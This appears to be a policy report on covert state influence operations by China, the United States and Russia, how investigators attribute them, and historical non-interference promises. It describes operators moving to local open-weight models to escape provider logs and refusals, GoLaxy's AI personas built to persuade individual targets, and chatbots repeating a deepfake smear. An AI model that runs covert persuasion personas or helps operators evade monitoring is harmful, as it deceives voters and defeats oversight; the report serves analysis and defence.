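In late 2025 a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to polish internal reports on "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of fake accounts. The reports also described operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and forging documents from an American county court to try to get a platform to remove an account.

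One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) drew more than 300 shares or comments. The unit compiled these figures itself and had a strong incentive to impress its superiors.

The same user asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report, so the campaign had gone ahead anyway, probably with Chinese models on the operators' own computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, replied that she did "not see any basis for this accusation", as Savov reported in *OpenAI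 says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*.

In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first group used ChatGPT to write comments that posed as the views of ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Its operators seem to have worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The second group attacked American tariffs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put the activity in the lowest category of the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

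OpenAI is an interested party because it needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. But it also wrote that the public's concerns were real and that the posts had attracted almost no engagement, which a firm trying to exaggerate the threat would not emphasise.

### The GoLaxy documents

An institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, a Beijing company, in 2010. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages that appeared to be GoLaxy's internal papers. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson made the leak public that August, and the university later posted the archive. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, introduces the archive.

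The papers describe a system for persuading people one at a time. GoLaxy collects a target's social media posts, builds a psychological profile and uses DeepSeek's model to run a fake persona that talks to the target and adapts to the replies. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that the files include dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The researchers say the company has run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but nobody has published evidence that one of its personas contacted an American.

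The design may also be less powerful than it sounds, since personal data added little to a chatbot's effect in the British experiments. If GoLaxy has an advantage, it would be in getting people to talk to a persona at all, which was the weak point of the Wisconsin campaign.

GoLaxy's relation to the state is unclear. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls the company. GoLaxy says it has no affiliation with any government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Goldstein told The Record that a section on government relationships disappeared from the company's website after The New York Times asked it for comment. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) write only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" intelligence and military institutions.

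### American operations against China

The main evidence of an American operation inside China comes from three former officials who spoke to Reuters. *Trump launched CIA covert influence operation against China* (2024) reports that President Trump authorised the campaign, which began in 2019. A small CIA team used false identities on Chinese social media to turn opinion against Xi's government, and leaked damaging intelligence to news outlets abroad. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Ordered Secret CIA Influence Campaign Against China*, the team used its false accounts to allege that the Communist Party was hiding dirty money overseas and wasting funds on projects in other countries.

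The officials gave Reuters no specific examples but said the stories were based on fact. If so, an agreement that banned only disinformation would have allowed the campaign.

The Pentagon's operation was larger and is better documented. In 2020 the US military created accounts that posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese face masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first the Philippines was due to receive (Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024)). Reuters identified at least 300 of these accounts on X. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer said, as quoted in a Democracy Now! interview with one of the reporters. Trump's defence secretary approved the campaign and the Biden administration ended it, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health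 and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*. Nobody has measured whether it led anyone to refuse a vaccine.

The Pentagon has since changed its methods. In 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika exposed well over 100 pro-Western fake accounts, some with AI-generated profile photos, and the Pentagon ordered a review. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) traced a newer network of seven news sites with links to the military. One of them, Entorno Diario, published in Latin America until 2025. About 70 per cent of its 553 recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to present China's role in the region favourably. Most of the facts were accurate, but the choice of stories and misleading connections between them slanted the coverage. For example, one article linked a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital.

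| Operation | Role of AI | Largest audience measured | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamouflage in US elections | AI-made posts in some campaigns | 1.5 million views for one video | China denied interfering |
| Chinese police campaign against Takaichi | Probably Chinese models on local machines | 108 views for one image | China denied it |
| GoLaxy | Profiles and personas, by the company's own account | None | The company denied government ties |
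| CIA accounts on Chinese social media | None reported | None | The CIA declined to comment |
| Pentagon vaccine campaign | None reported | None | A senior defence official confirmed it |
| Pentagon-linked news sites | An AI-generated newsreader | 67 million views on X | The sites disclose US government funding but not the Pentagon |

AI contributed almost nothing to the largest audience. Entorno Diario's Spanish account drew more than 56 million views with 227 posts, while its English account drew 2,426 views with 135 posts of similar content. DiResta attributes the difference to someone paying X to promote the Spanish posts. A limit on persuasive models would not have affected this network, but a rule requiring state-funded advertising to name the ministry paying for it would have.

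Three of the six operations mainly targeted people in third countries, and GoLaxy's reported campaigns were in Hong Kong and Taiwan. If the two governments promised only not to use AI covertly on each other's public, both could still use it on people in the Philippines, Japan and Latin America. Negotiators could extend the promise to any covert operation that concerns the other party, wherever it takes place, but each government would then give up a tool it uses against the other's influence abroad.

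### How investigators identify an operator

Investigators often start by looking for accounts that joined a platform in the same week, post the same unusual hashtag and share the same cartoon, since unconnected people rarely do all three. The progress report on the Takaichi campaign mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's staff searched for it and found accounts on several platforms, many of them created in late October 2025. One had earlier insulted Li Ying, a dissident whom Chinese police had previously targeted. Such patterns can show that one group runs many accounts and can link it to an older network, but they cannot show who ordered the operation, and a third country could imitate them.

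The websites, servers and payments behind the accounts give firmer evidence. DiResta noticed that four of the newer Pentagon-linked sites shared a Google tracking tag with an older site that named US Central Command as its sponsor. Google's public register of advertisers showed that General Dynamics Information Technology was running advertisements for all seven. That company had held the contract for the military's original network of sites in 2008. Such records can identify a contractor almost beyond doubt, though DiResta cautions that they do not prove who commissioned or edited the articles.

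An AI provider's logs can show how an influence operation prepares content before publishing it. OpenAI can compare the text its models generated with what later appears online. In a Russian case, it found six of the seven messages generated from one prompt on six different X accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57, apparently because the first account had far more followers. Logs can prove that a user asked for particular content, but not that the user's claims about an employer or a result are true.

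A leak can reveal clients and plans that no outsider could observe, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone carried out the plans or that they worked. GoLaxy was selling to security agencies, so it had a motive to exaggerate, and someone could also have altered the leaked files.

Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a human source, can link an operation to the official who ordered it, but a government that publishes the intelligence may lose the source. In October 2026, people familiar with US intelligence said that China-backed attempts to influence the US midterms had targeted specific races relevant to US–China policy (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). They named no race, account or official, so Beijing could dismiss the charge and the public could not judge it.

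Contractors make it harder to prove that a government ordered a campaign. If investigators traced one to a company in Hangzhou or Virginia, that company's government could say it had acted alone. An agreement would work better if each government accepted responsibility for any company that it, or one of its provinces or states, pays to shape opinion abroad. Investigators could then prove a breach with contracts and payments, without finding a government order.

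### Operators who run their own models

When an operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider has logs of the work, and no company can refuse the request, close the account or match drafts to posts. OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead only because the user returned to ChatGPT to polish the progress report. A more careful operator would have used the same local model for that too.

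Investigators can still see an influence operation's accounts, websites and payments after it moves to open-source models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network, also called Storm-1516, that had made this move. Investigators still identified at least 200 of its new websites, but they could no longer see its plans and had lost much of the evidence about how it used AI.

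A ban on AI-assisted operations would therefore be harder to verify than a ban on all covert operations, because an investigator would also have to prove that a machine wrote the posts. Inspecting data centres would hardly help with a model that fits on a laptop. Provider logs still have some value, since both groups that OpenAI exposed in June used ChatGPT even though capable Chinese models were freely available, a choice OpenAI could not explain.

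### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared of a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, and accused him of misconduct. The man was probably AI-generated. The real Zyon Lewis, whose name the video used, said he was not the man in it (Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026)). More than 850,000 people saw the video in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

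Russia would not be a party to a US–China agreement, so Talarico would have faced the same video even if both countries had kept their promises. Russian operations also seem more effective than Chinese ones. In October 2026 OpenAI put a Russian operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. On this evidence, a deal with Beijing would remove the less effective foreign propaganda aimed at Americans.

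The video's false claim also spread through chatbots. On the morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim when testers from NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, blames a "data void", a period when a rumour is online but no reliable outlet has reported on it yet.

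Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident, but other Russian operators have targeted chatbots deliberately. CASM Technology, a British research laboratory, found that chatbots cited falsehoods from one propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, Drozdiak reported. In January 2026 NewsGuard found that 11 leading AI tools repeated false claims in more than 28 per cent of its tests. Both figures come from questions on subjects where falsehoods were circulating, so the rate in ordinary use is surely much lower.

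Because Google and Microsoft did not intend to persuade anyone, a rule against political use would not apply to them. A provenance label on the video would not appear in a chatbot's written answer. Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when there is little information on a subject, as many search engines do. Either government could require such warnings without an agreement, or companies could add them voluntarily.

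### Slant in the other country's chatbots

A chatbot can also favour a government's views because of how its developer trained it. *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms* (Cook, 2026) identifies Chinese AI models and the messaging app WeChat as two channels that researchers had barely examined before the election. American developers now use Chinese models widely, so a voter may be talking to one inside an American-branded product.

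In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The center later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English. Americans who use these models in Chinese may therefore be the most exposed to their slant.

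These tests do not show that Beijing was trying to influence Americans. A model trained to satisfy China's content rules keeps its slant when the developer offers it abroad. An agreement that treated every slanted answer as a covert operation would in effect require China to change its censorship rules. Asking developers to publish how their models answer an agreed list of questions in both languages would be more practical. Users can also remove some of the slant from an open-weight model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects censored in China.

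The American government also tries to influence what chatbots say. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, which gives companies a commercial reason to meet it. Far fewer Chinese citizens would notice the effect, because China blocks the main American chatbots. American models can also fail to identify American propaganda. X users asked the chatbot Grok about 31 times to check posts by Entorno Diario, and in the replies that DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed individual claims but never identified the site as government-funded.

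Nobody has measured how much such slant changes opinions. The covert assistant in the eight-week field experiment had almost no effect, which suggests that occasional slanted answers would have little effect too. But its users could easily find other opinions on basic income, while someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure dispute in the South China Sea may never look elsewhere.

### American offices that tracked foreign influence

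The United States has reduced its ability to detect these operations. The Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which brought together findings from the intelligence agencies. It argued that they curtailed free speech, Drozdiak reported. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies also weakened before the midterms. "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down," said Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation.

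The intelligence agencies still collect information, as the anonymous briefings in October show. But private firms made most of the public discoveries of 2026, and their coverage is patchy. On 29 October Cook wrote that public reporting had identified no visible Chinese activity aimed at the midterms, and Graphika published its findings on Spamouflage the next day. A lack of reports may only mean that nobody has looked yet, or that a company has chosen not to publish.

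Independent researchers also correct exaggerated alarms. In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks, three linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that such researchers sometimes found that networks with alarming numbers of fake accounts had attracted almost no audience. Without that check, a government could mistake a large but ineffective operation for a serious breach and abandon an agreement over it.

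To verify a promise about covert influence, Washington would need an office that could compare companies' findings with secret intelligence and decide which cases to raise with Beijing. The offices it closed did part of this work, and it could rebuild them without China's consent. Washington would also need consistent judgments from the president. Trump has repeatedly rejected intelligence findings that Russia helped his 2016 campaign, yet in a televised address in summer 2026 he accused China of interfering in the 2020 election. Beijing could reasonably suspect that such accusations depended on whom they helped.

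Chinese platforms have to verify users' identities and give the police access to their records, so Beijing can trace a fake account run by the CIA on Weibo more easily than Washington can trace a Chinese-run account posing as a Texan on X. But Beijing rarely publishes evidence that outsiders can check, so its accusations would be no easier to settle than Washington's.

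## Earlier promises not to interfere in another country's politics

The Soviet Union promised in 1933 to stay out of American politics, and ninety years later Xi Jinping reportedly gave Joe Biden a similar assurance. In between, governments drew up a convention on hostile radio broadcasts, and Russia repeatedly proposed a mutual promise of non-interference, which the United States refused. These promises and proposals concerned speeches, radio and fake accounts rather than AI, but the disputes over them would probably recur under an agreement on AI persuasion.

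### The Roosevelt–Litvinov letters, 1933

The United States had refused to recognise the Soviet government since the revolution of 1917. One of its objections was to the Communist International, or Comintern, a Moscow-based organisation that directed communist parties abroad, including the American one. On 16 November 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt agreed to establish diplomatic relations, and the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, gave him a letter of promises in return.

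*Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933) records the Soviet Union's promise not to interfere "in any manner" in American internal affairs. The Soviet Union agreed to restrain its officials and every organisation under its "direct or indirect control", including any it funded, from "overt or covert" acts that might harm American order or security. It also agreed not to allow any group on its territory that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order.

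These terms were unusually wide. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), a German law journal article on protests against Comintern propaganda, compares them with earlier Soviet promises to other countries. Britain's trade agreement with Russia of March 1921 banned hostile propaganda, but within six months Britain was complaining about Comintern speeches. Litvinov replied that being based in Moscow did not make the Comintern part of the Russian government, just as a socialist federation based in Brussels was not part of the Belgian one. The British answered that Lenin and Trotsky sat on the Comintern's executive. The promise to Roosevelt seemed to settle this argument, because it covered groups that the Soviet government allowed on its territory as well as those it controlled.

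Roosevelt promised much less in return. He pledged only that the executive branch would follow the same policy "within the limits of the powers conferred by the Constitution and the laws". He could therefore let American newspapers, parties and émigré groups go on attacking the Soviet government without breaking his promise. An American president would need a similar clause today because of the speech law already described.

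Washington believed it had ended the Comintern's direction of American communists. Moscow had gained recognition and ambassadors, and the promises did not name the Comintern.

### The protest of 1935

The State Department began monitoring American communists at once to see whether Moscow was keeping its word. In August 1934 Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent a list of five breaches to William Bullitt, the ambassador in Moscow. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*, the Comintern's executive had met in Moscow the month after the letters and adopted a programme that bound the American party. In January 1934 the executive had sent a radio message urging the *Daily Worker*, the party's newspaper, to become a "collective agitator". Hull also counted American communists' attendance at meetings in Moscow as a breach in itself.

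The *Daily Worker* had printed the radio message, and Hull's other evidence included a published transcript of the Moscow meeting, so attribution, which is difficult with fake accounts, was hardly an issue in 1934. The two governments disagreed about whether the Soviet state was responsible for an organisation that operated openly.

Bullitt complained to Litvinov in person that October. By then a dispute over Russia's old debts was doing more damage. The two leaders had left the debts to later talks, which collapsed on 31 January 1935. Within a week Washington abolished its consulate general in Moscow, according to the State Department's *List of Papers*.

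The Comintern then held a world congress in Moscow, from 25 July to 20 August 1935, at which American communists spoke. While it was still meeting, Acting Secretary of State William Phillips asked Bullitt to judge how far Moscow had broken its promise and what Washington should do about it (Phillips, 1935, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*). The letters set no standard for measuring a violation, so Washington had to rely on its ambassador's opinion.

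Bullitt delivered a formal protest on 25 August to Nikolai Krestinsky, Litvinov's deputy. If it concerned the congress, Krestinsky told him, "I can tell you before reading it that it will be rejected". Bullitt (1935) reported the exchange that afternoon in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*. In the note, the United States warned of "the most serious consequences". Two days later the Soviet government replied that it had accepted no "obligations of any kind with regard to the Communist International". The Soviet ambassador in Washington had meanwhile complained to the press about anti-Soviet propaganda by American parties and organisations.

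Hull had the stronger argument about the text. In a statement on 31 August he said that the promise plainly covered the Comintern, and that a government with absolute power over organisations on its territory could not claim it was unable to stop one. But he gave the statement to the press instead of sending a second note, because the US government did not want relations to deteriorate further. The Press Association's *Russian Reds* had already reported that the United States did not intend to break off relations, so the serious consequences never came.

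There was also little evidence of harm. Five days after delivering the protest, Bullitt reported that the congress's published resolutions contained "no important reference to the United States". Ending diplomatic relations over speeches to a small party would have been disproportionate, and Washington had prepared no smaller penalty. It had already granted recognition, the main thing Moscow wanted, on the day it received the promise.

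A modern government could use the same defence for a contractor that ran fake accounts. The 1933 letters already covered organisations that took government money, so broad wording alone does not prevent that defence. Negotiators could name the known organisations in the agreement, which would settle whether it applied to them. But a government could still set up or hire another.

### The broadcasting convention of 1936

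A year after the protest, 28 countries signed a convention on radio, which had made it easy for a government to speak directly to people in other countries. The *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937) required each member to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people in another member country to disturb public order, or that encouraged war. Members also had to stop any statement likely to harm international understanding if the broadcaster knew, or should have known, that it was false. If a statement was later found to be false, the broadcaster had to correct it as soon as possible.

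Private stations had to obey the same rules, which governments were to write into the stations' licences. In a crisis, every station had to check the accuracy of its news on international relations before broadcasting it. If diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, one government could take another to arbitration or to the international court in The Hague. Before doing so, the two governments could agree to consult a committee of experts.

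The convention therefore had a standard based on whether a statement was known to be false, and someone other than the parties to apply it, both of which the Roosevelt–Litvinov letters lacked. Its main weakness was its membership. In March 1938 the British prime minister told the House of Commons that eight countries had ratified or joined the convention and that neither Germany nor Italy had signed it, according to Hansard (1938). It took effect the following month, 17 months before the Second World War began. The United States and China never joined, and the Soviet Union signed in 1936 but did not ratify.

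The Soviet Union finally ratified the convention in 1982, while it was jamming Western radio broadcasts to its citizens. The United Nations' official membership record, *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, lists the conditions Moscow attached. No other government could take the Soviet Union to court without its consent, and it kept the right to "take any measures to preserve its interests" against violations and other hostile acts. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Mongolia and Afghanistan submitted their papers in 1984 and 1985, and they also refused to be taken to court without their consent. Under these conditions, a government could use the convention's ban on hostile content to justify jamming a broadcast, and no court could decide whether the broadcast had broken the rules.

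The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain left between 1982 and 1985. The evidence only partly supports the idea that the Soviet move drove them out. The Dutch gave notice about two weeks before the Soviet ratification arrived, and France said that its new broadcasting law was incompatible with the convention. Britain, however, formally objected to the Soviet conditions in 1983 and left less than two years later. Whatever their reasons, the convention had begun with several democracies among its members and became more useful to governments that wanted to keep foreign broadcasts out. An agreement on false AI content could also help governments keep foreign content out if it let each of them decide which foreign content was false.

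### Russia's offers, 2017 to 2020

On 17 July 2017 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, brought the State Department a draft agreement under which each country would promise not to interfere in the other's domestic affairs. BuzzFeed News revealed the offer that December. Its report, as summarised in Metro US's *Trump administration turned down major anti-meddling pact with Russia*, linked the offer to American officials' fear of Russian interference in the 2018 midterms and Vladimir Putin's fear of American interference in his re-election that March.

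The Trump administration refused for several reasons. Intelligence officers warned that it would be hard to ensure Russia's compliance. An investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election had recently begun, so any deal with Moscow on the subject would have been politically awkward. A State Department official objected that the United States would have to "give up democracy promotion in Russia".

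The American Interest's *What Happened Indeed* (2017) explains why that last objection mattered so much. After fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections of December 2011, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that Russians deserved fair elections and accountable leaders. Putin later claimed that her words had signaled American agents to stir up protests. Russia expelled the US Agency for International Development in 2012, partly because it had supported the election-monitoring network GOLOS. Clinton had spoken publicly, and the agency listed its grants online. If a promise had covered such acts, the United States would have had to stop doing things it was proud of in exchange for Russia ending activities it denied.

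Moscow tried again on 7 June 2018, when it gave the State Department a draft letter modelled on the 1933 exchange, according to TASS's *Russia ready to exchange non-interference guarantees with US, says source*. The Russian source said that Washington refused again, arguing that the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 allowed it to promote democracy in Russia. Both countries had signed that act, which includes principles on non-intervention and human rights, so each side could cite it in support.

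Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov repeated the offer in Washington in December 2019, at a joint press conference (*Secretary Michael R. Pompeo and Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov*, 2019). He called the accusations of Russian interference baseless. He also said that from October 2016 until Trump's inauguration, Moscow had repeatedly asked through a confidential channel to see the facts behind them and had received no answer. Lavrov had a clear motive to present the exchange this way, and Washington would have risked exposing its sources by answering. Even so, his account illustrates a risk for the new AI incident channel, which could easily carry accusations and denials without settling any of them.

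Lavrov's denial also made it hard to judge how much the offer would achieve. The promise would change nothing if Russia had never interfered, and if it had, Washington had no reason to expect an honest answer when the next set of fake accounts appeared. A country can offer a mutual promise without confessing, though The American Interest treated the 2017 offer as confirmation that Russia had interfered in 2016.

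Putin made the last of these offers in September 2020, less than six weeks before the American presidential election. He proposed that Russia and the United States guarantee not to use digital and other high-tech means to intervene in each other's affairs, "including into electoral processes", VOA reported. He also proposed an agreement on preventing incidents in the information space, based on a 1972 accord that kept American and Soviet warships from provoking each other at sea, according to China Daily (2020).

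The United States answered in October, when the Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers with cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid, the 2018 Winter Olympics and other targets. The department had already charged their unit over the 2016 election. Assistant Attorney General John Demers called Putin's proposal "dishonest rhetoric and cynical and cheap propaganda" (Demers, in *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*). The attacks made a new Russian promise difficult to believe, although they broke no earlier promise to the United States, which had declined to exchange any.

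Some specialists thought that refusal was a mistake. In *Can Washington and Moscow Agree to Limit Political Interference?* (2019), Samuel Charap, an American, and his Russian co-author Timofeev considered mutual rules possibly the best way to stabilise relations. They called the 1933 letters an unfortunate model, because both countries had meddled extensively in each other's affairs during the Cold War. Charap had earlier told BuzzFeed that Russia was unlikely to restrain itself without some agreement, and that better defences and threats of retaliation would probably not be enough. Russian operations did continue, as the Talarico video showed, which is consistent with Charap's prediction but does not show that an agreement would have stopped them.

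### Xi's assurance to Biden, 2023

The Washington Times (2023) reported that before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the research organisation RAND urged Biden to warn Xi, publicly and privately, against using AI to interfere in the 2024 elections. Biden raised the election in a brief private exchange. Two people familiar with the talks told Lyngaas and Lee, writing for CNN, that Xi said China would not interfere in the presidential election. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the same assurance to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Bangkok about two months later.

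Nobody has published Xi's exact words. *Biden, Xi exchange warnings on 2024 election and Taiwan* (Miller, Tang and Hussein, 2024) reports that the subject came up again when the two presidents spoke on 2 April 2024. When Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing later that month, a reporter asked him whether China was violating the commitment. He replied that the United States had seen "evidence of attempts to influence and arguably interfere", as quoted in The Nation's *US has seen evidence of China trying to interfere*. But Sullivan did not specifically discuss the election when he held talks in Beijing that August, according to a transcript published by the American Presidency Project.

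In the autumn, American intelligence agencies judged that China was not trying to affect the outcome of the presidential race, but was trying to influence congressional races by working against candidates of either party whom it considered hostile, especially over Taiwan. China may largely have kept Xi's assurance if it covered only the presidential election, as CNN's sources described it, but broke it if Biden understood it to cover every contest on the ballot. Biden could have asked Xi to include congressional races, although Xi might then have refused to promise anything.

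In their annual threat assessment, published early in 2024, the agencies had said that even if Beijing limited its own activity, people it did not directly supervise might try to influence the election in ways they thought would please it. In 1935 the Soviet government had denied responsibility for an organisation that its own leaders ran. But a provincial police unit or a contractor looking for business might really act without orders. American voters could then see the same fake accounts even if Xi was telling the truth about his instructions.

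Xi gave up very little with this assurance, because it repeated China's stated policy of not interfering in other countries' internal affairs and expired with the election. On the day of the San Francisco meeting, Senator Edward Markey said that nothing Xi told Biden would bind later presidents and that the United States needed laws instead. Such laws could control American conduct but not China's.

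### The meaning of "interference"

International law only partly defines interference. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that unlawful intervention involves coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system. Arming rebels is clearly coercive, but most lawyers would hesitate to call a chatbot coercive for arguing with voters, even under a false name, because the voters can still ignore it.

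American intelligence agencies define "interference" more narrowly. In their assessment of the 2020 election, it meant only efforts aimed at the election's technical side, such as voter registration or the counting of ballots. They used "influence" for any foreign effort to affect the election, including propaganda. Under these definitions, China could have filled American social media with accounts posing as voters without interfering. This may be why Blinken said "arguably".

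Chinese officials use the word "interference" much more broadly. They routinely accuse the United States of interfering in China's internal affairs when it criticises arrests in Hong Kong, receives the Dalai Lama or sells weapons to Taiwan. If the two presidents simply promised not to interfere in each other's politics, Beijing could cite the next American statement on Hong Kong as a breach and consider itself released from its own promise.

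### The information-security codes

The same disagreement has divided governments at the United Nations. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary International Code of Conduct for Information Security. Under the code, states would cooperate to curb information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' "political, economic and social stability" or their "spiritual and cultural environment". China could have used this clause to ask the United States to act against a website run by Tibetan exiles, or a newspaper that investigated the wealth of Chinese leaders' families.

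The four countries, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised code in January 2015. It no longer mentioned the spiritual and cultural environment. Under its new language on stability, states would promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs or to undermine their stability. But governments would still be asked to help curb information that incited separatism or extremism. The code recognised freedom of expression but stressed that governments may restrict it for reasons such as national security and public order. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

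American officials feared that the codes would give international approval to censorship. They preferred the term "cybersecurity", which means protecting networks and data from attack. "Information security", as China and Russia use the term, also includes protecting a society from hostile ideas. Putin's 2020 proposal was also about "international information security", so American lawyers had reason to interpret its promise of non-intervention based on the earlier codes.

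The Chinese and Russian fear had some basis, since the CIA later ran the kind of campaign on Chinese social media that the 2015 code would have prohibited. Since 2016 the United States has also treated foreign propaganda under false names as a security threat, which brings it closer to part of the Chinese position. The remaining disagreement is about openly published criticism. Xi's phrase in Washington, guarding against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", does not settle it, because Americans might apply the phrase to a deepfake of a candidate and a Chinese censor might apply it to a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen Square.

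### A promise limited to covert state operations

Supporters of a narrower promise argue that governments can avoid this dispute by regulating who is speaking and whether they hide it, rather than what they say. Its central sentence might read: "Neither government will use false identities, or pay others to use them, to influence political opinion in the other country." Nobody would have to decide whether a message was true, extremist or harmful to stability. The promise would bind only governments and the people they pay, so it would give neither government a reason to censor its own citizens.

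The table applies three texts to the same five acts. The first column of results shows how the Soviet promises of 1933 would apply to each act if they had bound the government responsible for it.

| Act | 1933 promises | 2015 code | Covert operations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police unit runs accounts that pose as foreign voters | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A state broadcaster openly attacks the other government online | Arguable | Arguable | No breach |
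| A foreign minister calls another country's election unfair | Arguable | Arguable | No breach |
| An aid agency publicly funds election monitors abroad | Arguable | Probably no breach | No breach |
| An unpaid volunteer runs fake accounts without orders | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | No breach |

The narrow promise excludes the arguable cases, so it avoids the American objection of 2017 about democracy promotion. After that refusal, the political scientist Kimberly Marten suggested something even narrower, an "anti-doxing agreement", according to PONARS Eurasia's *Due to Putin's paranoia about US meddling in Russia's upcoming election*. Doxing here means publishing private material to damage someone, as happened with Democratic Party emails in 2016. Marten thought Putin might accept because he feared a release of compromising material about himself before his election.

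But the arguable cases include most of what Beijing complains about. A promise that did not cover American speeches, broadcasts and declared grants would protect China only from operations like the CIA's, whose present scale is unknown. Chinese negotiators might accept that as a first step, or they might demand broader wording and revive the old dispute.

American organisations that support activists in China often keep the recipients' names secret to protect them from arrest. If a recipient published articles about corruption without disclosing its American funding, Beijing would call that a covert operation, with some justification. Washington would have to accept disclosure, stop the funding or negotiate an exception. China might then ask for its own exception, perhaps for overseas associations that receive help from its embassies.

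Narrow wording also would not settle who was behind a particular account. The two governments could reduce the damage by agreeing in advance on a list of prohibited acts, as Hull tried to do alone in 1934, and on a procedure for complaints. The complaining side might hand over a list of accounts, and the other would have 30 days to close them or explain why it could not. It would not have to admit that its officials had run them, which would suit governments that always deny such operations. The complaining side could then check whether the accounts stayed closed and whether similar ones replaced them.

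## The 2015 US–China promise on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for its own industries. Of all the promises the two countries have made, this one most resembles a limit on covert AI persuasion. Each government kept its hackers and agreed only to stop using them for one purpose. Detected Chinese intrusions were already falling by then, and by 2018 American companies and officials were reporting that the theft had resumed.

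### What the promise covered

The United States and China made a political commitment that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). China published the same sentence in its own list of results, China Daily's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). In September 2026, by contrast, the two governments could not agree on what to call their AI dialogue.

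The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so either government could still hack the other's agencies without breaking it. In the summer of 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials suspected China, but the promise would not have prohibited this theft, because the records were useful to spies rather than to companies.

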